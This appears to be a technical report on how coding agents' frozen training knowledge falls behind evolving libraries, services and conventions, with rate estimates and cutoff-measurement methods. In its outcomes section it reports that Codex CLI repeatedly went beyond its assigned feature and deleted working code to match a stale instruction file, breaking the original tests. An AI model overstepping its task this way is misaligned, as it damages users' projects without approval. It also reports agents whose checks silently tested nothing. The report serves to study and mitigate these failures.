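# Outdated Knowledge in Deployed AI Agents: How Fast Models Fall Behind Changing Software, and What to Do About It

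## How a deployed agent's knowledge falls out of date

A coding agent is a language model that writes and changes software by using tools to read files, edit them and run commands, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. The model learned programming from text collected up to a certain date. Libraries, services and project conventions keep changing after that date, so part of what the model learned becomes wrong while the agent is still in use.

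GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs such as tests for software projects, gives a small example. A project describes its jobs in a workflow file, and a typical job begins by copying the project's code onto the machine that will run it. A ready-made component called actions/checkout does the copying. On 2 October 2026 its latest release was v7.0.1. When Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents tasks of this kind, the agents wrote version tags from memory and looked none of them up. One such line was:

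```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v4
```

The line works, but it is three major versions behind.

### Cutoff, release and retirement

One of the two agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights then stay fixed, even while the agent works. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the training cutoff for Opus 5.5, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model came out on 22 September 2026, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks product lifetimes. A developer needs the months in between to finish training the model and test it.

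Then the model goes into service, usually for a year or more. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the specification page for an earlier model, lists a training data cutoff of August 2025 but a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025. Such a gap is expected because people keep writing about a month long after it ends, so the training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. The model came out on 24 November 2025, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets its retirement for 22 January 2027, after which requests to it fail. By then, its reliable knowledge will be about 20 months old. An OpenAI model had a similar wait before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and a model directory's entry for *GPT-6 Astra* dates the release to 3 September.

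Operators have reason to keep a model for as long as they can, because a replacement may behave differently on their tasks and they have to test it first. The model's knowledge may also be older than its cutoff date, since it may default to library versions that were already old when its training data ended. The time between the release of those versions and the cutoff is the version lag. The age of the model's knowledge is the sum of the version lag, the time from cutoff to deployment, and the time in service.

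### Agents, dependencies and versions

The model only produces text. A program called the harness runs the model in a loop. It passes the model a task, carries out the tool calls that the model writes (such as opening a file or running a command), and returns the results for the next step. Claude Code and Codex CLI are two widely used harnesses. A harness can also run hooks, which are checks at fixed points, such as before a file is written, regardless of the model's output.

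Most of the code in a modern project comes from outside packages, called dependencies. The project lists them in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` in Python, and an installer fetches them from a public index called a registry. In GitHub Actions, the workflow file serves as the manifest.

A version number such as 7.0.1 has a major, a minor and a patch part. By a common convention, maintainers raise the major number when they make a breaking change, which is one that causes working code to fail or behave differently. A floating tag such as `@v4` fetches the newest release whose major number is 4. A pin fixes one exact version. In a Python manifest, `requests==2.31.0` is a pin, while `requests>=2.31.0` also allows every later release.

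Maintainers usually deprecate a feature first, which means that it still works but is due to be removed. GitHub (2025) announced such a schedule for Node 20, the JavaScript runtime that checkout v4 uses. Node 20 would reach the end of its support in April 2026, GitHub's machines would switch to Node 24 by default in June, and removal would follow in the fall. GitHub revised the June date twice, so even a model trained on the original notice would have the wrong day.

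Old software versions are a security risk because attackers can read about their flaws. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities and normally applies to particular versions. A project that stays on an affected version keeps the flaw even when a fixed release exists.

### Four causes

An agent can write outdated or mismatched code for four different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

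The simplest is that the API changed after the cutoff. An API is the set of functions, parameters and behaviour that a library or service offers to other programs. Anthropic's own API used to accept a setting called `temperature`, which controls how random a model's output is. Anthropic removed it in the API version dated 21 October 2026, four months after the cutoff of Opus 5.5:

```python
client.messages.create(
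    model="claude-opus-4-6",
    max_tokens=500,
    temperature=0.2,   # error 400 under API version 2026-10-21
    messages=messages,
)
```

Training text from June could contain hints of this at best. Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected non-default values under earlier API versions. The agent needs newer information at run time, or a newer model.

A newer model may not help where the change came before the cutoff and older usage still dominates the training data. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a test with the SharePoint Framework, a toolkit for extending Microsoft's SharePoint. The team was preparing a new command-line tool to replace a generator that had been in use for years:

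```bash
yo @microsoft/sharepoint   # old generator: what the agent ran
spfx create                # new tool
```

The agent wrote the old command from memory even when the prompt named the new tool. Microsoft's explanation is that the old tool had ten years of tutorials, answers and repositories, while the new one had about six months of material. In one evaluation, the model wrote in its reasoning that a new tool might exist, but then chose the established one. Microsoft doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, so the case shows how this can happen, but not how often.

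The checkout example has the same cause, at least in part. Version 7 became generally available only on 18 June 2026, the month of Opus 5.5's cutoff. But the commit history of *actions/checkout* shows the maintainers preparing v5.0.0 on 11 August 2025, about ten months earlier, so the training data could have included v5. The agent still wrote v4. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) found 204 uses of deprecated APIs in projects built with Lovable, a service that generates applications from written requests. It attributes them to the same imbalance, though it took that explanation from earlier literature. An explicit statement that the old tool has a replacement helps here, as does a check against the registry.

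Sometimes the project is on an old version deliberately and the agent writes for a newer one. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, introduced the name `trapezoid` in version 2.0 for a function that version 1.26 calls `trapz`:

```python
# requirements.txt: numpy==1.26.4
area = np.trapezoid(y, x)   # AttributeError: not in 1.26
area = np.trapz(y, x)       # correct for this project
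```

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, call such errors anachronistic because the code is right for some version of the library but wrong for the one in use. They trace the errors to training that compresses code from many versions into a single set of weights, with nothing to keep the versions apart. More recent training data does not fix this and may make it worse. Requiring the latest version of every dependency does not fix it either. Sharma and colleagues saw both of their agents rightly choose old Kotlin releases for a project that had to run on Java 7, and an old Go package because later releases needed a newer Go than the machine had. The agent has to read the manifest and write code for the versions listed there.

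The remaining cause is old documents outside the model. Agents depend heavily on retrieval, which fetches documents or data at run time and places them in the model's input. They also read instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a team records its build commands and conventions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, describes how these systems find the files. Codex joins every AGENTS.md from the project's root folder down to the current folder, and Claude Code also keeps a directory of stored notes for each project. Any outdated information in those files enters the model's input too.

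Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, found a real instance in pyflow, a tool for analysing programs. Its tests moved to another folder in July 2026. People edited the instruction file twice afterwards and left the old command in place:

```bash
pytest tests/ifds            # in AGENTS.md; the folder is gone
pytest tests/analysis/ifds   # where the tests are now
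```

Agents follow stale lines in an instruction file even when the code contradicts them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction file asked for one convention while all the existing code used another, for example `print` versus `logging`. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness delivering the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, since developers train models to rank instructions higher. Developers have good reason to keep that ranking because it protects agents against malicious text hidden in files and web pages. Both models in the experiment were recent, and a newer model would read the same stale file, so someone still has to correct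 the file or tell the agent which source takes precedence.

Retrieval from outside the project can fail in the same way. In two of Sharma and colleagues' runs, an agent queried a public index of Java packages, but the index was out of date.

A coding agent can give an outdated answer to a request that is word for word the same as one it answered correctly a year ago. The model is the same too, and only the correct answer has changed, so a monitor that watches for unusual requests will not detect the problem. Machine-learning engineers have usually used "drift" to mean data drift, in which the inputs change, as when a fraud detector trained on one population of customers meets a different one. The older literature's "concept drift", a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, is closer to what happens here. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) uses the term "temporal misalignment"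 for the mismatch between fixed training data and changing software.

### Three outcomes

Whatever the cause, the code that results can do one of three things.

A call that doesn't match the installed software or current API can fail immediately. The `temperature` request returns an error, and `np.trapezoid` stops the program. This is the least dangerous outcome for an agent, because the harness passes the error message back to the model, which can look up the current API and try again.

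Outdated code can still run even when it is deprecated or insecure. In *Update GitHub Actions workflow dependencies*, Hidaka, a contributor to the project-management software Redmine, quotes a message that GitHub showed for workflows using `actions/checkout@v4`. It said that the component runs on deprecated Node 20 and "may not work as expected". The jobs still ran. Tests that check only whether code works will count such cases as successes. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored a model on tasks that offered both a current API and a deprecated one that still ran. The model passed 30.49% of the tasks if deprecated calls counted and 21.95% if they did not, so more than a quarter of its apparent successes relied on a deprecated call.

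An old version of a tool is not necessarily insecure, and GitHub's checkout action is an example. Some workflows run with a project's secret credentials when an outsider proposes a change. If the workflow also copies and runs the outsider's code, an attacker can steal those credentials. GitHub (2026) made version 7 refuse the common forms of this mistake, and announced that every supported major version would do the same from 16 July 2026. Workflows that use the floating tag `@v4` would receive the protection automatically, but those pinned to an exact v4 release would keep running without it, with no error to prompt anyone to upgrade.

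Or the code can behave differently without an error. NumPy 2 changed how it combines numbers of different precision:

```python
np.float32(16777216) + 1.0   # 16777217.0 in NumPy 1.26, 16777216.0 in NumPy 2
```

The same line now loses the 1. Outdated conventions can cause similar trouble. Xu and Wu cite an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents followed a stale rule to use floating-point numbers for amounts of money, although the existing code stored whole cents.

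When an agent acts without review, code that runs but is deprecated, insecure or gives a different result is a greater safety problem than code that fails. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model consults documentation only when something reveals a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated call that still runs reveals no gap. A person may notice the problem later. Hidaka, for example, read the warning and sent in a patch. An agent that finished its task before the workflow ran would not have seen the warning.

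Even an agent's own checks can appear to succeed without testing anything. Mehtiyev and colleagues planted small bugs in pyflow and asked agents to fix them. When the instruction file gave a stale test command, the test program could not find the folder named in the command and ran nothing. But the agents had passed its output through `tail`, a command that shows the last lines, so the system reported `tail`'s success instead of the test program's failure. In 19 of 40 such runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the fix tested nothing. The agents usually noticed within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the harm was mostly wasted effort. None of them corrected the instruction file, so the stale command remained for the next session.

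Xu and Wu ran Codex CLI 80 times without guidance on which source to follow. In 20 of those runs, it went beyond the feature it had to add and rewrote working code to match the stale file, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when Xu and Wu restored them. File edits were approved automatically, so nobody could stop the rewrites beforehand.

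## How fast APIs, dependencies and conventions change

The faster software changes, the sooner an agent's knowledge of it causes trouble. Maintainers signal some of these changes through version numbers. Under the usual convention, semantic versioning, a minor or patch release should not break existing code. Several studies have measured how often that is true.

### Breaks in releases labelled safe

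The newest measurements concern crates, the packages of the programming language Rust. *CratesBump* (Hassnain, 2026) randomly sampled 450 releases, each from a different crate, and used a program to compare each one's public API with that of the previous release. The program could check 305 of them, and Hassnain read the code behind every break it flagged. At least 14.9% of the minor releases and 8.7% of the patch releases broke the public API. In 20 of the 24 confirmed cases, ordinary code that used the crate would no longer compile. The sample had only about a hundred releases of each kind, so the rate for minor releases could plausibly be from 9% to 23%.

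These are minimum rates. The program misses most changes of type, such as a parameter that used to accept text and now needs a number. It also misses any function that keeps its signature (its parameters and return type) but behaves differently. Hassnain cites a Java study that found two to four times as many APIs with changed behaviour as with changed signatures. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review of 97 studies, give an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning:

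```python
model = SVC()   # default gamma="auto" in version 0.21, "scale" in 0.22
```

In their example, this line led to 5% accuracy under the old version and 82% under the new one, with no error in either.

Older studies of Maven Central, the main registry for Java, found higher rates of breaking changes, but the rate fell over time. Raemaekers and colleagues, as cited by Chen and colleagues, found at least one breaking change in 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases. Ochoa and colleagues later found that the share of non-major releases with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. For Go, Hassnain cites breaking changes in 28.6% of non-major upgrades.

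Breaking changes that maintainers label also matter, and they may matter more for agents. Most crates never reach version 1.0, and Cargo, Rust's package manager, treats a step from 0.4 to 0.5 as a major release. By that rule, 35.4% of the two million releases in Hassnain's dataset are labeled as breaking. These releases rarely affect existing projects, because a dependency on 0.4.5 accepts only versions below 0.5.0 by default. Hassnain calculated that only 2.2% of dependency links would have picked up such a release automatically. But an agent starting a new project may install 0.5 and still write the calls it learned from 0.4.

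### Breaks per release, per API and per project

Comparing these figures requires checking what each one counts. For the thousand most-downloaded crates, Hassnain reports that an early version of the same checking program found breaks in 3.2% of releases, while *Accelerating package expansion in Rust through development of a semantic versioning tool* (2023) reports violations in 173 of the 1,000 crates, or 17.3%. A crate with many releases has more chances to break the rule at least once, so the share of crates can be much higher than the share of releases.

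A break in a package also doesn't mean a break in the projects that use it. On average, no other library ever calls 87% of the public methods on Maven Central, and Ochoa and colleagues found that breaking changes affected only 7.9% of client projects. Suppose a popular Java library makes seven minor or patch releases a year, and 16% of such releases contain a break. The chance that at least one of the seven does is

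1 − 0.84⁷ ≈ 70%.

If each breaking release affects 7.9% of the projects that use the library, the expected number of breaks for one project is

7 × 0.16 × 0.079 ≈ 0.09 a year,

or about one every eleven years. A project with 50 such dependencies would still face four or five a year. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different samples, but it shows how one ecosystem can produce both alarming and reassuring numbers.

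*I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) directly measured how dependency updates break packages in npm, the JavaScript registry. About 12% of packages with dependencies, and 14% of their releases, broke when a dependency made a minor or patch release. Minor and patch releases caused 44% of all the breaks that reached a package.

The size of the update also matters. In one Maven study that Chen and colleagues summarise, 4.35% of updates to the next version broke the client, compared with 11.58% of updates straight to the latest version. An agent whose knowledge is two years old is in the same position as a client updating straight to the latest version, because it has to handle all the intervening changes at once.

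A rate per API measures the share of a library's functions that have changed. It comes closest to what an agent needs, because an agent writes individual calls. But it counts a function that every program uses and one that nobody uses equally. Chen and colleagues report that popular methods break about as often as unpopular ones.

### How long a deprecated API survives

He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, traced 830 deprecated APIs in 33 widely used libraries. They wrote a call to each one and ran it against successive releases until it failed. In 68.6% of cases, the call still ran in the release that announced the deprecation. In the other 31.4%, it had already stopped working, so users had no overlap period in which to switch.

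That second share may overstate how often users had no warning, because He and Xiao date the announcement to the first changelog entry that names both the old API and its replacement. Some libraries may have printed a vaguer warning earlier. They report lifetimes in releases, not months, but their counts imply that at least 73% of the old calls had failed by August 2025.

An old function can disappear from view while its code is still in the library. JAX, a library for numerical computing, kept the internal definition of one function but withdrew the public name:

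```python
jax.tree_flatten(params)   # runs in JAX 0.5.3, fails in 0.6.0
jax.tree.flatten(params)   # current name
```

Maintainers often delete an old definition but leave an alias that redirects the old name to the new code, so the old call still works. This is more common than the opposite case, where the definition remains in the source but the call fails. An agent that searches the source for a definition can therefore wrongly conclude that a working call is gone or that a broken one still works, so running the call is a better test.

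Many Java maintainers give no deprecation warning. Raemaekers and colleagues found deprecation tags in only 5.4% of 22,205 Maven packages. By contrast, one firm in *Strategic API Analysis and Planning* (2019) reported that it usually keeps deprecated APIs for many years and very seldom retires any.

### Published schedules

Some changes follow a calendar, so an operator can plan for them. The Python language has had a new version every October since 2020, and its developers support each version for five years. Their compatibility policy normally requires a warning in at least two releases before a removal, which gives users about two years. Python 3.11 deprecated 19 old standard-library modules in October 2022, and Python 3.13 removed them in October 2024. One of them handled web forms:

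```python
import cgi   # warning in Python 3.11 and 3.12, error from 3.13
```

Under SPEC 0, a support policy shared by scientific Python projects, a project can drop support for a Python version three years after its release, and for a version of a core package such as NumPy after two. NumPy 1.26 came out in September 2023, so projects that follow the policy have been free to require NumPy 2 since September 2025. Under NumPy's own policy, developers should warn users for at least two releases, or about a year, before removing a feature.

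The Node.js project also publishes end dates in advance. Node 20 came out in April 2023 and its support ended in April 2026, as planned. GitHub switched away from Node 20 because of that date.

A web service can put a shutdown date in its replies. Two internet standards, RFC 8594 from 2019 and RFC 9745 from 2025, define headers for this, which are lines of metadata that accompany a response:

```http
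Deprecation: @1767225600
Sunset: Thu, 31 Dec 2026 23:59:59 GMT
```

The first line gives the deprecation date in seconds since 1970 (here, 1 January 2026), and the second gives the time when the service may stop responding. Most client libraries return only the response body to the calling program. An agent that tests its code will see a normal result and miss the notice unless the harness records the headers.

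GitHub releases major versions of its checkout action at irregular intervals. Version 4 was the newest major version from September 2023 to August 2025, and versions 5, 6 and 7 then came out within about ten months. A model with a cutoff in July 2025 would have known the latest major version at that time but been three behind by the following June. The long-run average of about one major version a year would not have predicted the gap of nearly two years or the three releases thatquickly followed.

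### Changes of convention

Old conventions often keep working, so neither an error nor a warning tells the agent that people now do things differently. Project layout is an example. Next.js, a framework for building websites, used to define the page at `/about` with a file in a `pages` folder. In May 2023 its developers declared a different layout stable and began recommending it for new projects:

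```text
pages/about.js       # older layout, still works
app/about/page.js    # newer layout
```

If an agent puts a file in the old location in a project that uses the new layout, the page will work, but the project's maintainers will then have two systems to understand.

Configuration formats can fail more quietly. Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, moved its settings from a JavaScript file into the stylesheet with version 4 in January 2025. It no longer looks for the old file by itself:

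```css
/* Tailwind 4 ignores the old settings file without this line */
@config "./tailwind.config.js";
```

If an agent writes the old file and omits the line, the project's custom colours will be missing from the page, but a test that checks only whether the site builds will still pass.

Maintainers can even change how they number releases. Sharma and colleagues saw an agent look up the MySQL connector for Java and find version 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chose 9.7.0 instead "for predictability". It had found the correct version, but the number did not fit the pattern it had learned.

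Security advice changes too. Many older systems force users to choose a new password every 90 days. The US standards institute NIST advised against such rules in 2017 and prohibited them in its revised 2025 guidelines, but code that enforces them still runs correctly. Advice on updates also changed after attackers published malicious versions of popular packages in 2025. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), a monitoring company's study of tens of thousands of applications, recommends waiting about a week before installing a new release. It also recommends pinning each GitHub action to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of its code, but 71% of the organisations in its data never do. Most of the public workflow files that a model could learn from probably don't either.

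Website certificates show how a convention can change in stages. A TLS certificate lets a browser verify that it has reached the right site, and it expires on a fixed date. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime:

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
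| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

An agent that remembers the 398-day limit might schedule a renewal once a year:

```cron
0 3 1 1 * /usr/local/bin/renew-certificate   # every 1 January
```

The job would run without an error, but the certificate would expire months before the next renewal. The limits apply to publicly trusted certificates, and a company's internal ones can last longer. Any model with a training cutoff after April 2025 could have learned the whole timetable, but it would still need today's date to determine which limit applies.

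### How far human-maintained projects lag

Projects that people maintain are also out of date, often by a year or more. In *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025) examined packages that use any of the 500 most popular Java libraries, as of May 2023. They called a pin stale if a newer release with the same major version was already available when the package came out. Of 244,819 packages that used these libraries directly, 61% had at least one stale pin. The median stale pin was 370 days and seven versions behind, hence the rough figure of seven releases a year used above.

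Upgrading would usually not have harmed security. The number of known vulnerabilities stayed the same in 87% of the possible upgrades, fell in 10% and rose in 3%. The packages were behind even though Vikram and colleagues did not count major upgrades, which people have the most reason to postpone.

Datadog's data are more recent and cover software in use at companies. Datadog reports that the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version in January 2026, up from 215 days a year earlier. Java was furthest behind, at 492 days. The median was 295 days for services deployed less than once a month and 172 days for those deployed daily. It is unclear exactly what these numbers measure, because Datadog describes counting days since the latest update to a library's "current major version". It also says that it excluded public libraries, which is odd for a study of outside dependencies.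 The comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the overall median.

Shorter support periods also leave more services on unsupported versions. Datadog found unsupported language versions in 23% of services written in Go, where each version gets a year of support, and in 13% of those written in PHP, where each gets four years.

How a project declares its dependencies makes a large difference. Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, followed 16,094 dependencies of leading npm, PyPI (Python) and Cargo packages, with data up to August 2024. They estimated how quickly each kind of declaration led to an outdated version, compared with an exact pin:

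| Declaration | Example | Rate of becoming outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pin | `1.2.0` | 1 (baseline) |
| Accepts new patch releases | `~1.2.0` | 0.75 |
| Accepts new minor and patch releases | `^1.2.0` | 0.44 |
| Accepts any newer release | `>=1.2.0` | 0.01 |

The tag `@v4` in a GitHub workflow belongs in the third row, so it becomes outdated as soon as version 5 appears. It may also miss security fixes, because maintainers don't always repair older major versions. Rahman and colleagues found 4,219 vulnerabilities that affected several major versions but had a fix in only one.

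People often delay updates out of a sensible concern that they will break something. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on software security. The most common reason they gave for delaying fixes was the risk of breaking something, named by 28%, while 22% named lack of time. 60% said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside dependencies in their code. ActiveState helped pay for the survey and its chief executive wrote the article, whose advice to get dependencies from a vetted source may suit the company's business.

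Given how common stale pins are, an agent that picks an old version is not unusual. In Sharma and colleagues' Java tasks, the agent with Opus 5.5 wrote an outdated version in 20% of runs, and the one with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 63%. The second figure is close to the 61% of Maven packages with a stale pin, but the two are not equivalent. Sharma and colleagues' test is stricter because it also counts old major versions as outdated. However, the agents had less reason to use old versions, because they were adding dependencies for new tasks and had no years of accumulated code to protect. A person doing the same tasks could have looked up the latest release.

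### Yearly rates for three ecosystems

*When LLMs Lag Behind* provides the best available counts for estimating the yearly rate of change per API. It collected documented changes from release notes, and lists 26 APIs that maintainers deprecated, removed or modified in NumPy 2.0 to 2.2, and 68 in SciPy 1.12 to 1.15. These releases span about 15 and 18 months, counted from the release before each series, so about 21 NumPy APIs and 45 SciPy APIs changed per year. Coverage figures from Cipollone and colleagues imply that NumPy has about 2,560 public APIs and SciPy about 3,630, so roughly 1% of each library's public APIs change in a year.

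The true rate is higher, because *When LLMs Lag Behind* left out changes with incomplete documentation and deprecations with no named replacement. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a change. Cipollone and colleagues include new functions and every signature change, and they count 33% to 71% of APIs as evolving across 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy.

In the table below, only the new-versions column uses nearly the same unit in every row, and even those versions differ in their effects. A yearly Python release may remove a few modules that most projects never import, while a new major version of the checkout action makes every older tag out of date.

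| Pace | Example | New versions a year that may break code | Changes within them | Typical notice before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Python itself | 1 | 19 standard-library modules removed in October 2024 | About two years |
| Middling | NumPy and SciPy | About 2.5 each | At least 21 APIs a year in NumPy and 45 in SciPy, about 1% of each | About a year in NumPy |
| Fast | GitHub's checkout action | 3 in the year from August 2025 | The whole component, since a workflow names a single version | No fixed period; about a year for Node 20 |

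## Estimating how soon a fixed model is out of date

An agent's operator can use the yearly rate of change and the age of the model's knowledge to estimate the chance that a task depends on something that has since changed.

### Establishing the cutoff

The developer's documentation is the place to start, but the dates in it can mean different things. Anthropic gives two dates each for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's are February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data as a whole. For software the earlier date is safer, because the training data covers its last months thinly. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but a limit of January 2025 in some domains. An operator who saw only the later date could overestimate how recent the model's knowledge is in those domains by 14 months.

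Other developers publish less. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek has disclosed only that it collected some of the data for its V4 Flash model by about May 2025. Alibaba publishes no cutoff for its Qwen3.5 models.

When a model has no usable cutoff date, a test can estimate one from what the model knows. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source actually ends. They tested which of several successive versions of a source each model fitted best, and often found a date far from the published cutoff. One reason is that recent web crawls still contain many old copies of pages. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to text, so it works only on models whose weights are public.

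Later tests need only the model's answers. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, such as the date on which a named actor died. They scored each answer from 0 to 2, put the scores in order of date, and ran an algorithm that looks for sudden drops. They also asked each model for its own cutoff:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in the score |
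|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None | September 2023 | September 2023, July 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

Asking a model is a poor way to find its cutoff. Measured against the last drop, the models' answers were wrong by 3 to 24 months, some too early and others too late.

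Several models' scores dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. But scores for models from nine developers dropped in February 2023, so the questions may have become harder then, or the developers may share a data source. Refusals also complicate the test, because developers train some models to decline questions about events after a declared date, which can hide knowledge that a model has.

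Two newer tests use financial facts. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models a date and asked 20 times for the market outcome that followed. Jia set each model's cutoff at the last month for which it recalled an outcome in more than 10% of attempts. Three small models only guessed, so Jia gave them no cutoff. Of the seven remaining models with a published cutoff, five had a measured cutoff three to eight months earlier than the published one, one had the same cutoff, and one had a cutoff a month later. A full audit of a mid-priced model, including the cutoff test and other parts, cost $19 to $30.

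Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy and estimated the model's cutoff as the first month at which the curve reached its later, low level. The estimate matched the published cutoff for Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was June 2026, four months after the published date. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, when guessing would give 25%. When they repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions, most of the estimates for Haiku 4.5 fell between July 2024 and April 2025. Jia's figure for the same model, October 2024, is within that range.

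A measured cutoff can thus be wrong by several months, and none of these tests asks about software.

### Why the cutoff alone misleads

A model with a later cutoff does not necessarily write for later versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, had ten models write a version number beside each Python library they used, and looked up when each version came out. Two of the models compare as follows:

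| | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | April 2024 | January 2026 |
| Median release date of chosen versions | July 2023 | June 2023 |
| Version lag | 9 months | 31 months |
| Model released | January 2026 | February 2026 |
| Age at release, from the cutoff | 21 months | 1 month |
| Age at release, with version lag | 30 months | 32 months |

Qwen's cutoff is 21 months later than Kimi's, yet the median version it wrote is a month older. Going by their cutoffs, Qwen was almost up to date at release and Kimi was nearly two years behind, but both were about two and a half years behind in the versions they wrote.

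Wang and colleagues obtained the cutoffs for Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 by asking the models, because the developers had published none. Both dates are doubtful. Li and colleagues put Qwen3.5-397B's cutoff at April 2025, which would reduce its version lag from 31 months to 22. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, the knowledge of Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, extended to news from January 2025. If K2.5's knowledge is at least as recent, its lag is 18 months or more. The large difference in lag between the two models may therefore come mostly from wrong cutoffs. Published cutoffs can also leave the lag uncertain, though by less. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Wang and colleagues use May 2025 and Cipollone and colleagues use August 2025.

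Fortunately, the cutoff cancels out of the age. Before the operator picks a day to measure on, the calculation is

age = (cutoff − median version date) + (today − cutoff) = today − median version date.

If the assumed cutoff is nine months too late, the version lag is nine months too long and the time since the cutoff is nine months too short, so the errors cancel when the two are added. An operator who can find out which versions a model writes by default can therefore estimate the age without knowing the cutoff.

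The version date also has weaknesses. Three quarters of Wang and colleagues' tasks came from questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2022, which may have steered the models towards versions from those years. A model might also habitually write `numpy==1.24.3` above code that would run equally well on a much newer release, so the version number may not reflect how current the model's calls are.

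Models also favor outdated information on subjects other than software. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. For one group of these units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89% to 100% of cases when the prompt contained no date. An undated question would therefore make most models that know about the reform appear unaware of it. For a deployed agent, the answer it gives by default is often what matters, since most requests do not mention that anything has changed.

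### The chance that something has changed

If an API breaks at random, r times a year on average, and the model's knowledge is A years old, the chance that the API has not broken in that time is exp(−rA). This follows from dividing the A years into many short steps, in each of which the chance of no break is slightly below 1. The chance of no break over the whole period is the product of these chances, which approaches exp(−rA) as the steps become shorter.

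A task usually relies on several APIs, and the model's knowledge is fully current only if all of them have survived. If they break independently, their survival chances multiply, which means that their rates add up:

chance of no change = exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)A)

chance of at least one change = 1 − exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)A)

The half-life is the age at which this chance reaches 50%. Setting the first expression to one half gives

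half-life = ln 2 / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ≈ 0.69 / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) years.

Doubling the number of APIs a task uses halves its half-life if the APIs change at the same rate. The same model can therefore be current enough for a short script but out of date for a large application.

### A worked example

Take a task with 20 APIs, each with an illustrative rate of 0.05 breaks a year, or one every 20 years. The rates add up to 1 a year and the half-life is about eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, seven months after its published cutoff of August 2025. Wang and colleagues put its version lag at about 16 months, so its knowledge was 23 months old on release day:

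```python
from math import exp, log

rates = [0.05] * 20
1 - exp(-sum(rates) * 7 / 12)    # 0.44, counting from the cutoff
1 - exp(-sum(rates) * 23 / 12)   # 0.85, counting the version lag too
log(2) / sum(rates)              # half-life of 0.69 years
```

After a year in service, the two chances are 79% and 95%. Counting from the cutoff makes the model look considerably more up to date on its first day than using the version lag does.

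These figures give the chance that at least one API has changed, not that many have. At 23 months, the expected number of changed APIs is about 1.8 out of 20. The agent would probably have something to correct, but most of its calls would be fine.

Rates of change measured in real ecosystems give very different estimates. For NumPy and SciPy, the counts from *When LLMs Lag Behind* imply that about 1% of APIs change each year. Python itself changes even more slowly, but its removals of whole modules can't be converted into a rate per function. At the fast end, *RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports at least 495 API changes in Rust between July 2023 and February 2025, but it gives no total number of APIs to divide by. GitHub's checkout action had three new major versions in a year, and this rate is easier to use in an estimate because a workflow depends on a single version of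 the action.

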